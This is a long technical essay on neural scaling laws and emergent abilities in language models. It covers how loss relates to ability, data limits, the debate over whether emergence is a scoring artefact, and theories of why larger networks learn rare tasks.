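In a 2020 essay, Gwern argued that GPT-3 supported the strong scaling hypothesis. He defined this as the view that once researchers have a design that scales well, they can simply train ever larger networks on ever more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on that data. Under the weak hypothesis, researchers still have to invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one, and large computers mainly help them search for those parts.

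Other statements lie between the two. Dario Amodei, a co-author of Kaplan's study who now runs Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that larger training runs give smoothly better results across a range of mental tasks. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. A month later, Altman described a relationship of the same form, saying that intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of resources. Neither man claimed there that training larger networks is sufficient for general intelligence. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* doesn't predict any particular trend.

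Under Kaplan's law for computation, the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation used in training, so every tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by 0.89. If intelligence were defined as the negative logarithm of the loss, it would rise by an equal amount each time, as Altman's formula requires. Altman did not define it that way, and there seems to be little reason to.

Hoffmann's formula predicts that each tenfold increase in computation, divided well between parameters and text, removes about 30% of the loss above L₀, the lowest possible loss. The gains therefore shrink: starting from Chinchilla, the next three increases would lower the loss by roughly 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04. Supporters of scaling can reply, as Kaplan and colleagues suggested, that the distance from L₀ matters more than the loss itself, and that a small reduction near L₀ might greatly improve what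 the model can do.

### Why loss is not ability

Besides a scaling law, the strong hypothesis requires that lower loss bring broader ability and that this ability become general before the loss levels off. The scaling formula doesn't predict whether either will happen.

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens matter little to whether an answer is right. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token solution whose correctness depends on one token. If the model's probability for the right token rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the loss on that token falls from 0.69 to 0.01. The average loss falls by only 0.0007, but the chance of a correct solution nearly doubles. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower the average loss by the same amount.

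Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on some exams despite its lower loss. It scored 32% in college mathematics, compared with Gopher's 37%, and also scored lower in formal logic. Each subject has only about a hundred questions, so these gaps may be due to chance.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, describe a result in which models trained on the same mix of text have about equal abilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size and design. This would mean that extra nodes help only by lowering loss, since a smaller network that reached the same loss by training for longer would be just as able. But the result can't be used to predict which abilities will come with a given loss. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as networks grow, which a smooth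 loss curve does not predict.

Loss no longer predicts ability when the training text changes. For example, adding more computer code may make a model better at programming without lowering its loss on ordinary prose.

The laws also concern text that resembles the training text. Kaplan and colleagues tested their networks on books, Wikipedia and other web pages, and the loss fell almost in parallel with the loss on the original kind of text. This is evidence of generalization, but only to other human writing. Zhao and Ren warn that both the exponent and the lowest possible loss can change with a new kind of data or training method. A fit to pre-training runs therefore doesn't predict scores on ARC Prize's unfamiliar puzzles or the effects of reinforcement learning.

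### How far a fitted curve can be trusted

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theory of their scaling laws and so could not tell when to trust them. Six years later, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, try to derive the power laws mathematically but still describe the theory as very limited. A scaling exponent describes one family of models over the range in which researchers measured it.

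The fits themselves have needed correction. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that one of their exponents lay between 0.454 and 0.455. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reanalysed the fit and, according to Shu and colleagues, criticised the study's confidence intervals as implausibly narrow. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a popular method of finding the best network size can give wrong answers even on perfect artificial data, because it approximates the loss curve with a parabola. They estimate that this error led Meta to train its Llama 3 model with about 60% more text, and correspondingly fewer parameters, than was ideal, wasting 6.5% of the training computation.

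The additive formula may also be too simple, because it implies that extra parameters help equally however much text there is. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), extra parameters helped less when there was less text, and extra text helped large networks more than small ones.

Extrapolation has nevertheless worked in several tests. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to small models of particle-physics data, then trained five more with up to 113 times the computation of the largest run in the fit. All five losses were within 1% of the prediction. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports similar accuracy for language models of up to 7 billion parameters, using a formula that also accounts for the quality and repetition of the text. Even a 1% error can matter, because Hoffmann's formula predicts losses for Gopher and Chinchilla that are less than 3% apart.

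Lourie and colleagues investigated how small scaling-law experiments can be. They fitted laws to networks with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. The result depended mostly on how thoroughly they tuned the training settings, such as the size of each weight change. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each network, they saw no law, and they got an accurate one only with 256. Small networks are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, which helps explain why earlier researchers thought small experiments were useless.

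The fitted laws made good predictions for sizes up to about ten times larger. Beyond that, laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs diverged because each sample gave a different estimate of L₀. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers can use small experiments to compare designs, but should not choose a design just because its fitted curve is lower at a much larger scale.

### Text and money

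By Hoffmann's estimates, a network with a trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Training a ten-trillion-parameter network could therefore use up most of the stock.

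The supply of training data grows much more slowly than the demand. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that web data grows roughly linearly while training computation grows exponentially, and that good code, mathematics, medical text and text in languages other than English are especially scarce. Developers can train on the same text more than once, but *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites research in which the benefit of repetition nearly disappeared after about four passes.

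Adding machine-written text may help. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) compared two networks with 8 billion parameters, trained on the same 10 billion tokens of documents. One trained on the documents four times, and its scores levelled off or rose slowly. The other trained on each document once, with automatically generated reasoning added, and kept improving, especially in mathematics. Both received the same amount of training, but the reasoning came from a model that had already learned from other text, so the second network may have benefited indirectly from more than 10 billion tokens.

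The other limit is the cost of computation. Doubling the nodes in every layer roughly quadruples the parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues recommend quadrupling the training text as well. Training then takes about 16 times as much computation.

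## Do new abilities appear suddenly as networks grow?

Scaling laws predict that loss falls smoothly as networks grow, but researchers have often reported that abilities appear suddenly. A small model fails a test completely, and a larger model of the same design passes it. These reports are the main evidence for a common reply to sceptics, that a large enough increase in size produces a qualitative change.

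### "More Is Different"

The idea comes from physics. In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson argued that even if everything obeys the same basic laws, someone who knows those laws can't simply work out how a large collection of parts will behave. Psychology is not applied biology, he wrote, nor is biology applied chemistry.

His explanation was "broken symmetry", which he later described, in a 1991 essay for the American Institute of Physics, as the ability of a large collection of simple objects to abandon the symmetry of the forces that govern them. For example, the forces between atoms favour no direction in space, and a liquid looks the same from every side. When the liquid freezes into a crystal, its atoms line up in rows that point in particular directions. The words "solid" and "liquid" apply only to large numbers of atoms, not to a single atom.

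Anderson wrote that such changes become mathematically sharp in the limit of infinitely many particles. A real ice cube has a finite number of atoms, so it melts over a tiny range of temperatures rather than at a single one.

*More Is Different* ends with an exchange set in 1920s Paris. Fitzgerald says that the rich are different from us, and Hemingway replies that they have more money. Like Hemingway, the sceptic describes a difference in quantity when claiming, in the third premise, that a larger network holds more knowledge of the same kind.

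### Emergent abilities in language models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) applied Anderson's idea to AI in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of score against size, the score stays near chance until the models reach some threshold size, then rises well above chance. They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models.

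Wei and colleagues' best-known example is arithmetic. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) report in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1% on three-digit addition, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Another example is the set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than the 25% expected from guessing, while models with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues also list the size at which each ability first appeared.

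| Ability | Model family | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Exams in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Gaining from a chain of thought on mathematics problems | LaMDA (Google) | 68 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion |

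GPT-3 did no better than chance on the test in the last row, even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be to blame. That guess was wrong, because Google later got above chance by training a larger model with the same basic design.

The size at which an ability appears varies between models, however. PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, scored above chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, did not, perhaps because it was trained on better text. Researchers first found that training on written instructions helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but others soon got similar results with 11 billion. Wei and colleagues accept that size is only one of several factors, and that some abilities may never appear no matter how large models become.

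Their definition brings together three questions that need different evidence:

- **Is the change sudden?** The score would have to leap over a narrow range of sizes.
- **Is it predictable?** Someone with only the smaller models would have to be able to forecast it.
- **Is it new in kind?** The larger network would have to work differently, and not just make fewer mistakes.

The sceptic's third premise concerns only the last of these. A child becomes an adult gradually, and a student whose mark rises from 49 to 50 may pass an exam without having learned anything important.

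### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Arithmetic answers usually earn a point only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. This is 3% for *p* = 0.5 and 59% for *p* = 0.9, so the model's score rises nearly twentyfold while its accuracy on single digits less than doubles.

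Schaeffer and colleagues connected this to scaling laws. Suppose the loss on each digit falls smoothly as a power of the number of parameters *N*:

L = (*N*/*c*)^α,

where *c* is a constant and α is negative. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right digit, *p* = e^(−L), and the whole answer is right with probability e^(−5L). The table works this out for α = −0.3, with which a tenfold increase in parameters halves the loss. The smallest model is guessing among ten digits.

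| Parameters | Loss per digit | Chance that a digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | 2.30 | 10% | 4.5 | 0.001% |
| × 10 | 1.15 | 32% | 3.4 | 0.3% |
| × 100 | 0.58 | 56% | 2.2 | 6% |
| × 1,000 | 0.29 | 75% | 1.3 | 24% |
| × 10,000 | 0.14 | 87% | 0.7 | 49% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the score in the last column appears to stay at zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes this effect stronger. A model that is right 0.3% of the time has a 73% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, which would make it look unable to add.

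The same reasoning makes the rise in three-digit addition scores look more gradual. If one treats every answer as having four digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting 32%, 53% and 95% of digits right. The first of these gains came from doubling the parameters and the second from multiplying them by about 13. There is no sign of a jump at 175 billion parameters, though no model was tested between the two larger sizes. This calculation is rough because errors in neighbouring digits are not really independent.

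Multiple-choice marking has a similar effect. A model scores a point only if it gives the right option the highest probability. With two options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 0.45 to 0.55 goes from zero to full marks. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between that probability and 1, improves only from 0.30 to 0.20.

### Removing jumps and making new ones

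Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring, counting the symbols they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each answer. Scores then improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. When they returned to all-or-nothing scoring with many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

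They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks from which Wei and colleagues had drawn many of their examples. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two of its 39 main scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, the jumps in its performance disappeared.

If scoring creates jumps, researchers should be able to produce them in other networks by changing the score. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with image networks, in which nobody had reported sudden abilities. One network compressed small photographs and rebuilt them, and its average error fell smoothly as the researchers added nodes. When they counted only the photographs rebuilt to within a fixed error, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters also improved smoothly, but the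 improvement looked sudden when the researchers gave credit only for getting several characters in a row right.

They also warned that some jumps will appear by chance. BIG-Bench has about 220 tasks, 40 scoring methods per task and 10 families of models, which makes about 88,000 combinations.

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that he saw no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The paper is more cautious, stating that language models might have emergent abilities and that its criticism applies to the ones researchers had claimed so far.

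### What the scoring argument leaves open

People often need the whole answer to be right. A bank cannot use a total with one wrong digit, and a program with one wrong line may not run. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that choosing a measure also means deciding what counts as mastering the task. The last column of the table may therefore be the one that matters to a user, who would see a useless tool become useful within a few increases in size, even though a researcher counting correct digits would see gradual improvement.

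The researcher could also have predicted the 24% in the fourth row by extending the trend in loss from the first three. But this requires knowing which smooth measure to follow, and Schaeffer and colleagues chose theirs after the jumps were known. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the scores were still flat, and this had not helped them predict the network size at which the scores would rise.

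Wei and colleagues also argued that all-or-nothing marking of final answers doesn't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps in multi-step problems rises suddenly above chance. They also pointed to jumps on classification tasks, which have no long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues can reply that those tasks use multiple-choice marking, but this does not explain the jump in the intermediate steps. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists did not think Schaeffer and colleagues' paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

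Some sharp differences between networks remain even when they are scored on a continuous scale. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small networks to add, starting them from different random weights, and tested them on sums of unfamiliar length. It scored each network by its worst loss on any token, which has no pass mark. The networks still fell into two separate groups, so the scoring method did not create the gap between success and failure. If larger networks end up in the better group more often, the average over many runs could rise smoothly even though each run either succeeds or fails. Developers of large models usually train each size only once, so they would see a jump.

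Depth can also create a real threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve only if it has enough layers for the problem's difficulty, and presents this as a strong counterargument to Schaeffer and colleagues. The result refutes the general claim that no ability has a threshold, but Schaeffer and colleagues did not make that claim. Nobody has shown that a minimum depth also explains the arithmetic and exam results.

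### Loss instead of size

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) asked whether abilities should be plotted against model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared the models' scores on 12 tests with their pre-training loss.

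On eight of the tests, including reading comprehension and general-knowledge questions, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were exams and school mathematics problems in each language. Scores on all four stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to climb. Models of different sizes lay on the same curve, the pattern Lourie and colleagues described.

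Du and colleagues also checked the two exam sets with measures that have no pass mark. The probability that the models gave to the right option also began to rise at a loss of about 2.2. The Brier score is less clear, since it was already improving before that point. They caution that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better answers. For example, a model that goes from being confidently wrong to spreading its guesses evenly will improve its Brier score without learning any history or law.

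This is good evidence that some abilities have a starting point. A developer whose models all had losses above 2.2 would have seen exam scores of 25% and had no hint that the next model would do better. It is weaker evidence of a leap, because scores rose gradually after the starting point. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to one mixture of text and one way of splitting it into tokens. Among Meta's LLaMA models, which trained on different text, models of most sizes again fell on one curve, but early in training the largest did worse than expected from its loss.

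Du and colleagues proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with a higher loss lack and models with a lower loss have. By this definition, adding nodes matters only as one way to lower the loss. LLaMA with 13 billion parameters scored higher than GPT-3 with 175 billion on the English exams, which Du and colleagues attribute to more training text and better filtering of it.

### A transition inside a small transformer

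If a network reorganizes itself during training, researchers should be able to observe the change. Grokking is one example, though in the addition network the sudden improvement came from a gradual internal change. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a similar change in ordinary language. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, and did this five times, from different random starting points. At intervals over 600 passes through the text, they had the model write 30,000 characters and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the Shakespeare text.

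Between passes 230 and 250, several measures changed together. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different wrong words peaked around pass 250 and then fell sharply. The model first wrote "y", then for a while also "yo", and finally "you". The loss fell smoothly throughout. Hong and Hong compare these changes to a phase transition, such as water turning to vapour, in which a material briefly passes through a disordered state.

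They also counted the correct words in each group of 21 and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. A ratio of 1 is expected for rare, random events, and a lower ratio means the counts are more regular. As training went on, the ratio for correct words fell below 1 and the ratio for wrong words rose towards 1. Hong and Hong interpret this as hidden order appearing in the model's use of words.

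Much of this pattern has a simpler explanation. If each of the 21 words is correct with probability *q*, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − *q* for correct words and *q* for wrong ones. As *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The ratios would therefore swap even if the words had no hidden order and the model simply got more of them right. Scoring whole words also sets the kind of threshold Schaeffer and colleagues warned about, because "you" counts as correct only if all three letters are right.

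Hong and Hong acknowledge that they studied one small network and one short text, and did not look inside the network. Because the experiment tested longer training and kept the network the same size, it cannot show what happens when developers add nodes.

### What would count as new in kind

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems and the brain, think that the whole debate about graphs misses what scientists mean by emergence. For them a property is emergent when the parts of a system organize themselves so that a much shorter description predicts its behaviour. Someone who wants to know how water flows through a pipe can use its pressure and total mass and ignore the positions of the molecules. The change need not be abrupt. They give five conditions, and expect at least some of them to hold when scientists use the term:

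1. **Scaling.** Adding parts of the same sort produces a new internal organization.
2. **Criticality.** The system changes rapidly from one organization to another.
3. **Compression.** The system works with a condensed internal model of its data.
4. **New building blocks.** It finds a small set of elements from which it can put together many cases.
5. **Generalization.** What it acquires on one task helps with different ones.

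A rising score satisfies none of these by itself. Krakauer and colleagues add that a program may do nothing useful until its last line is in place, and that nobody would call its sudden success emergent. They suspect that language models may be similar, because training adjusts every weight to fit vast amounts of human text. A crystal's complicated structure comes from simple parts, but much of a language model's structure comes from its training data, so researchers have to show that the network did more than absorb that structure. This argument is close to the sceptic's second premise, but it calls for evidence without denying that such evidence could exist.

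Some small networks come close to meeting the demand. Krakauer and colleagues mention Othello-GPT's internal board as a possible case of compression, though they doubt the board is very compact or has much effect on the network's moves. The addition network is a better example, because its rotation method involves compression, new building blocks and generalization. But it learned the method through longer training at a fixed size.

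Krakauer and colleagues find one unpublished study of image networks more persuasive. It found that as the networks' loss passed the peak of double descent, the statistical pattern in their weights changed in kind, which would mean the networks had reorganized and not just improved. They accept this as an emergent capability.

Krakauer and colleagues do not accept that the appearance of new abilities would be emergent intelligence. A calculator has many capabilities, but nobody calls it intelligent, because it cannot adapt one of its methods to a new purpose. Physicists have used the inverse-square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. Krakauer and colleagues hold that intelligence means doing "more with less", and that language models do more with more, because they have huge numbers of parameters and use a lot of energy. They wrote this in 2025. The new proofs of 2026 weaken any comparison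 with a calculator, but they do not show that the model used few resources to reach them.

Like Chollet, Krakauer and colleagues build efficiency into the meaning of intelligence, so their argument does little to challenge definitions based on competence across many tasks. They also leave open whether growth can reorganize a network. They say no theory separates the tasks a model can master by growing ("more is more") from those that need a new internal structure ("more is different"). To find out, researchers would have to compare the internal structures of networks of different sizes as well as their scores.

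## Why can a larger network learn tasks that a smaller one cannot?

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) explains which tasks a network can master by growing, which is part of the theory that Krakauer and colleagues found missing. Two explanations were already familiar. A small network may lack the room to represent a solution, or it may eventually learn the solution but need more examples than a large one. Huang and colleagues add a third explanation, that a small network may have room for a solution and still never learn it, however long it trains, because more common tasks in the same data take up its nodes.

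### Loss that more text cannot remove

Their argument starts from the scaling formula, in which too few parameters and too little text add separately to the loss. Unlimited text would remove the text term but leave the parameter term, A/N^α, unchanged. The table shows the results of Hoffmann's fitted formula for Chinchilla and for two smaller networks trained on unlimited text.

| Parameters | Training text | Predicted loss |
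|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 |
| 7 billion | unlimited | 1.87 |
| 1 billion | unlimited | 2.04 |

The network with 7 billion parameters could overtake Chinchilla if it had enough text, so Chinchilla's advantage over it is one of efficiency. The network with 1 billion could not catch up with any amount of text, because on this formula a network needs about 2.9 billion parameters to match Chinchilla's loss.

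Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may not hold for unlimited text. It also gives only an average, so it cannot show which parts of the data the smaller network fails to learn. To find out, they built a simple model that they could analyse exactly.

### Which features a network keeps

In this model, a network has to learn several tasks at once. Each task depends on its own set of features, which are properties of the input that help predict the answer. All the tasks share one hidden layer of N nodes, where N is the network's width, and each task has its own weights from that layer to the output. The nodes have no activation function, which keeps the mathematics simple.

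Each feature has a strength, which is the error that remains on the task if the network does not represent that feature. Its utility is

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature.

A missing feature therefore adds exactly its utility to the average loss. Huang and colleagues prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility, and that combining several features in one node cannot lower the loss further.

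Suppose the data contain a common task and a rare one, each with five features of strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. The table lists the feature that each extra node adds when the rare task makes up 5% of the data and when it makes up 12%.

| Width | Feature added (rare task 5%) | Utility | Feature added (rare task 12%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common, 1st | 0.950 | Common, 1st | 0.880 |
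| 2 | Common, 2nd | 0.238 | Common, 2nd | 0.220 |
| 3 | Common, 3rd | 0.106 | **Rare, 1st** | 0.120 |
| 4 | Common, 4th | 0.059 | Common, 3rd | 0.098 |
| 5 | **Rare, 1st** | 0.050 | Common, 4th | 0.055 |
| 6 | Common, 5th | 0.038 | Common, 5th | 0.035 |

When the rare task makes up 5% of the data, a network of width 4 learns nothing about it. A network of width 5 learns the rare task's strongest feature and cuts the error on that task by about two-thirds, from 1.46 to 0.46. When the rare task makes up 12% of the data, a network of width 3 is enough.

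The network of width 4 is large enough to learn four of the rare task's five features, and it would do so if it trained on that task alone. When it trains on both tasks, it learns none of the rare task's features because a fourth feature of the common task lowers the average loss slightly more than a rare one would, by 0.059 instead of 0.050.

Complexity has a similar effect. Suppose two tasks are equally frequent and have the same total feature strength, but one has a single feature of strength 1 and the other has five features of strength 0.2. The first task needs one node. The second needs five, each with a fifth of the utility of the first task's node. A network can therefore learn a simpler task instead of a complex one, even when the simpler task is less frequent.

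Huang and colleagues tested the theory by training networks on 32 tasks. In the simplest version, every task had a single feature, and the networks learned the tasks almost exactly in order of frequency, one for each extra node. In a version with several features per task, they extended some runs from 100,000 training steps to a million. Tasks that the networks had not learned by 100,000 steps did not start to improve, so slow training alone did not explain the failures.

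### How common tasks erase rare ones

The ranking describes the result of training. Huang and colleagues also explain how, during training, a small network loses what it learns about a rare task.

Picture the weights of a single node as an arrow. A common task pulls the arrow in one direction, and a rare task pulls it at right angles to that. When a rare example comes up, training turns the arrow slightly towards the rare task. Each common example that follows turns it part of the way back. If *s* is the size of a training step and θ is the small angle that the rare example produced, then after G common examples the remaining angle is about

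θ × (1 − 2*s*)^G.

With *s* = 0.01, 67% of the angle is left after 20 common examples, 13% after 100 and almost none after 500. Learning from the next rare example then starts again from almost nothing. When Huang and colleagues gave a simulated network a second node, each node specialized in one of the two tasks and the network retained the rare task.

More width helps because common tasks stop pulling once the network has learned them. Let δ be the part of the common tasks' loss that is still left, and λ the highest utility among their features. Huang and colleagues prove that the pull of the common tasks on the hidden layer is at most

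2 × √(λ × δ).

In the example with a 5% rare task, a network that uses two nodes for the common task still has δ = 0.203, which allows a pull of up to 0.88. With four nodes, the limit falls to 0.38. With five, it falls to zero because the network has nothing left to learn about the common task, and any further nodes are available for the rare task.

In one experiment, researchers withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied all the missing examples in a single batch, keeping the total number of examples the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but forgot it before the next. Wider networks kept part of what they had learned and built on it.

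### Planting a task in a language model's training data

Real text contains a vast number of tasks, and nobody knows how often most of them occur. Huang and colleagues therefore invented two tasks and added them to the pre-training text of OLMo, an openly published family of language models. They trained models of five sizes, labelled 4 million to 4 billion parameters (actually 7 million to 4.7 billion), on up to 210 billion tokens.

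For each task, the researchers picked 100 words at random and secretly assigned each a number from 0 to 99. An example consisted of two of these words and an answer. In the comparison task, the answer was one of two arbitrary words, depending on whether the first number was lower than the second, so "address analyze pony" meant that the number for "address" was lower than the number for "analyze". In the addition task, the answer was the word for the sum of the two numbers modulo 100. The networks trained on half of the 10,000 possible examples of each task and were tested on the other half.

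Comparison examples appeared at rates from roughly a thousand per batch to one every ten batches, with about four million tokens in each batch. Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models could. They also did well on unseen pairs, so they had learned the hidden order of the words instead of a list of answers. On the addition task, only the larger models trained with more frequent examples showed grokking, the delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing.

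Huang and colleagues also looked for the solution inside the models. One model that had learned the comparison task recorded the words' order along a single line in its first layer. When the researchers replaced a word's position on that line with another word's, the model's answer changed accordingly in 96% of cases. Models that had learned addition used repeating waves, like the small network that Nanda and colleagues examined. Both kinds of structure developed faster in larger models.

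Models of different sizes could train on the same text in the same order, so the tests isolate the effect of size fairly well. The smallest model also had half as many layers as the other four, which differed from one another mainly in width.

Du and colleagues and Lourie and colleagues described a pattern in which models with the same loss have about the same abilities, whatever their size. OLMo models of every size followed this pattern on the more frequent versions of the comparison task. At one example per batch, however, larger models did better at the task than smaller models with the same loss on ordinary text. The smaller models followed the same curve as the larger ones at first, then stopped improving one after another. Models with equal loss can therefore differ in rare abilities.

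### Measuring the interference

Huang and colleagues next measured whether ordinary text disturbed the comparison task. For the first-layer nodes that mattered most to the task, they calculated the direction in which all 10,000 examples together would push the weights. They then used cosine similarity to compare this direction with the push from each training batch. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

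| Model | Whole batch when it includes the task | Ordinary text alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | Swings wildly | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 300 million | 0.04 ± 0.04 | Close to 0 |
| 1 billion | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.0001 ± 0.02 |

In the largest model, ordinary text hardly affected the task's direction, while the task's own examples gave a small but steady push. In the smallest, ordinary text pushed the same weights strongly and erratically. The average push there is positive, so ordinary text sometimes pushed the right way by accident, and the average alone doesn't show that it erased what the model had learned. The evidence for erasing comes from a separate experiment, in which the model did worse on the task as the researchers spaced the same number of examples further apart.

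The study covers only two artificial tasks, and the gradient measurements cover one task and three models, none near the size of a commercial model. Huang and colleagues matched the frequency of their planted tasks to natural ones, such as adding two numbers below 100, and don't know whether the pattern holds for much rarer tasks. They varied complexity only in the simple model, because they found no good way to measure it in language. They also say that size is not the only way to learn rare tasks and that their explanation complements the other two. Planted tasks may also be unusually easy to lose because nothing else in the text supports them, whereas a rare disease shares symptoms, anatomy and vocabulary with common ones.

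### Scaling as a longer list of skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, had earlier explained scaling laws with a similar ranking, but without the competition between updates. They make three assumptions:

1. Knowledge comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm, and a network has either learned it or not.
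2. Networks learn the most useful quanta first.
3. The frequencies with which text calls on the quanta follow a power law, so the *k*th most common is needed with a probability proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1).

The loss that a network could still remove comes from the quanta it has not learned. Adding up their frequencies gives a loss proportional to 1/*n*^α after the network has learned *n* quanta. If every quantum needs the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to N, so this loss falls as a power law in N.

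With α = 1, for example, the most common quantum is needed for 61% of predictions, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. A network with 10 quanta lacks the one it needs for 5.8% of predictions. That share falls to 0.6% with 100 quanta and 0.06% with 1,000. In real text, predictions are spread far more evenly across quanta. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 in Pythia, a family of open language models. If the loss could fall to zero, halving it at that exponent would take about 4,000 times as many quanta.

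This theory also suggests how average loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. In each puzzle, the network had to tell whether an odd number of three particular inputs were on. Networks solved each puzzle only once they exceeded a rough threshold size. Because the thresholds differed, the average loss fell smoothly as the networks grew.

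The evidence from language models is weaker. On a few tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions depend on many quanta, and admit that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also took 10,000 correct predictions by the smallest Pythia model and sorted them into groups that seemed to use the same weights. In one group, the model was continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is compatible with the theory but does little to confirm it.

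*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model accurately predicts how loss falls with parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. Another weakness, according to Michaud and colleagues, is that extra parameters only add capacity in their model, while in practice larger networks also learn more from the same data.

Of the theories of scaling, this one comes closest to the sceptic's third premise, because it treats a larger network as a smaller one with a longer list. Michaud and colleagues compare it to Minsky's idea that a mind consists of many parts that are mindless on their own. But the list can include methods as well as facts. A network could continue "2534 + 7261 =" correctly by storing the answer, but storing the answer to every sum of that length would take a huge amount of space, whereas a method for adding covers them all.

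### When features share nodes

Both theories assume that a network with room for N features drops the rest. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that large language models work differently. These models represent over 50,000 tokens, and many more abstract concepts, with at most a few thousand numbers. They do this through superposition, in which features overlap instead of each having its own place.

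Three arrows on a flat sheet of paper cannot all be at right angles to one another, but they can point 120° apart. The overlap between any two is then cos 120° = −0.5, and its square, 0.25, measures how much one feature interferes with another. For *v* arrows of equal length in a space of *m* dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least

(*v* − *m*) / (*m* × (*v* − 1)).

With 50,000 features, the interference is about 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and about 0.00048 in 2,000. When there are far more features than dimensions, doubling the width roughly halves the interference.

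Liu and colleagues trained small networks and controlled the amount of superposition in them. With little superposition, the networks kept the most frequent features and ignored the others, as in the quanta model, and how loss fell with width depended on how common the features were. With strong superposition, the networks represented all the features, and loss was roughly proportional to 1/*m* for a wide range of frequencies. It fell at a different rate only when a few features were much more common than the rest.

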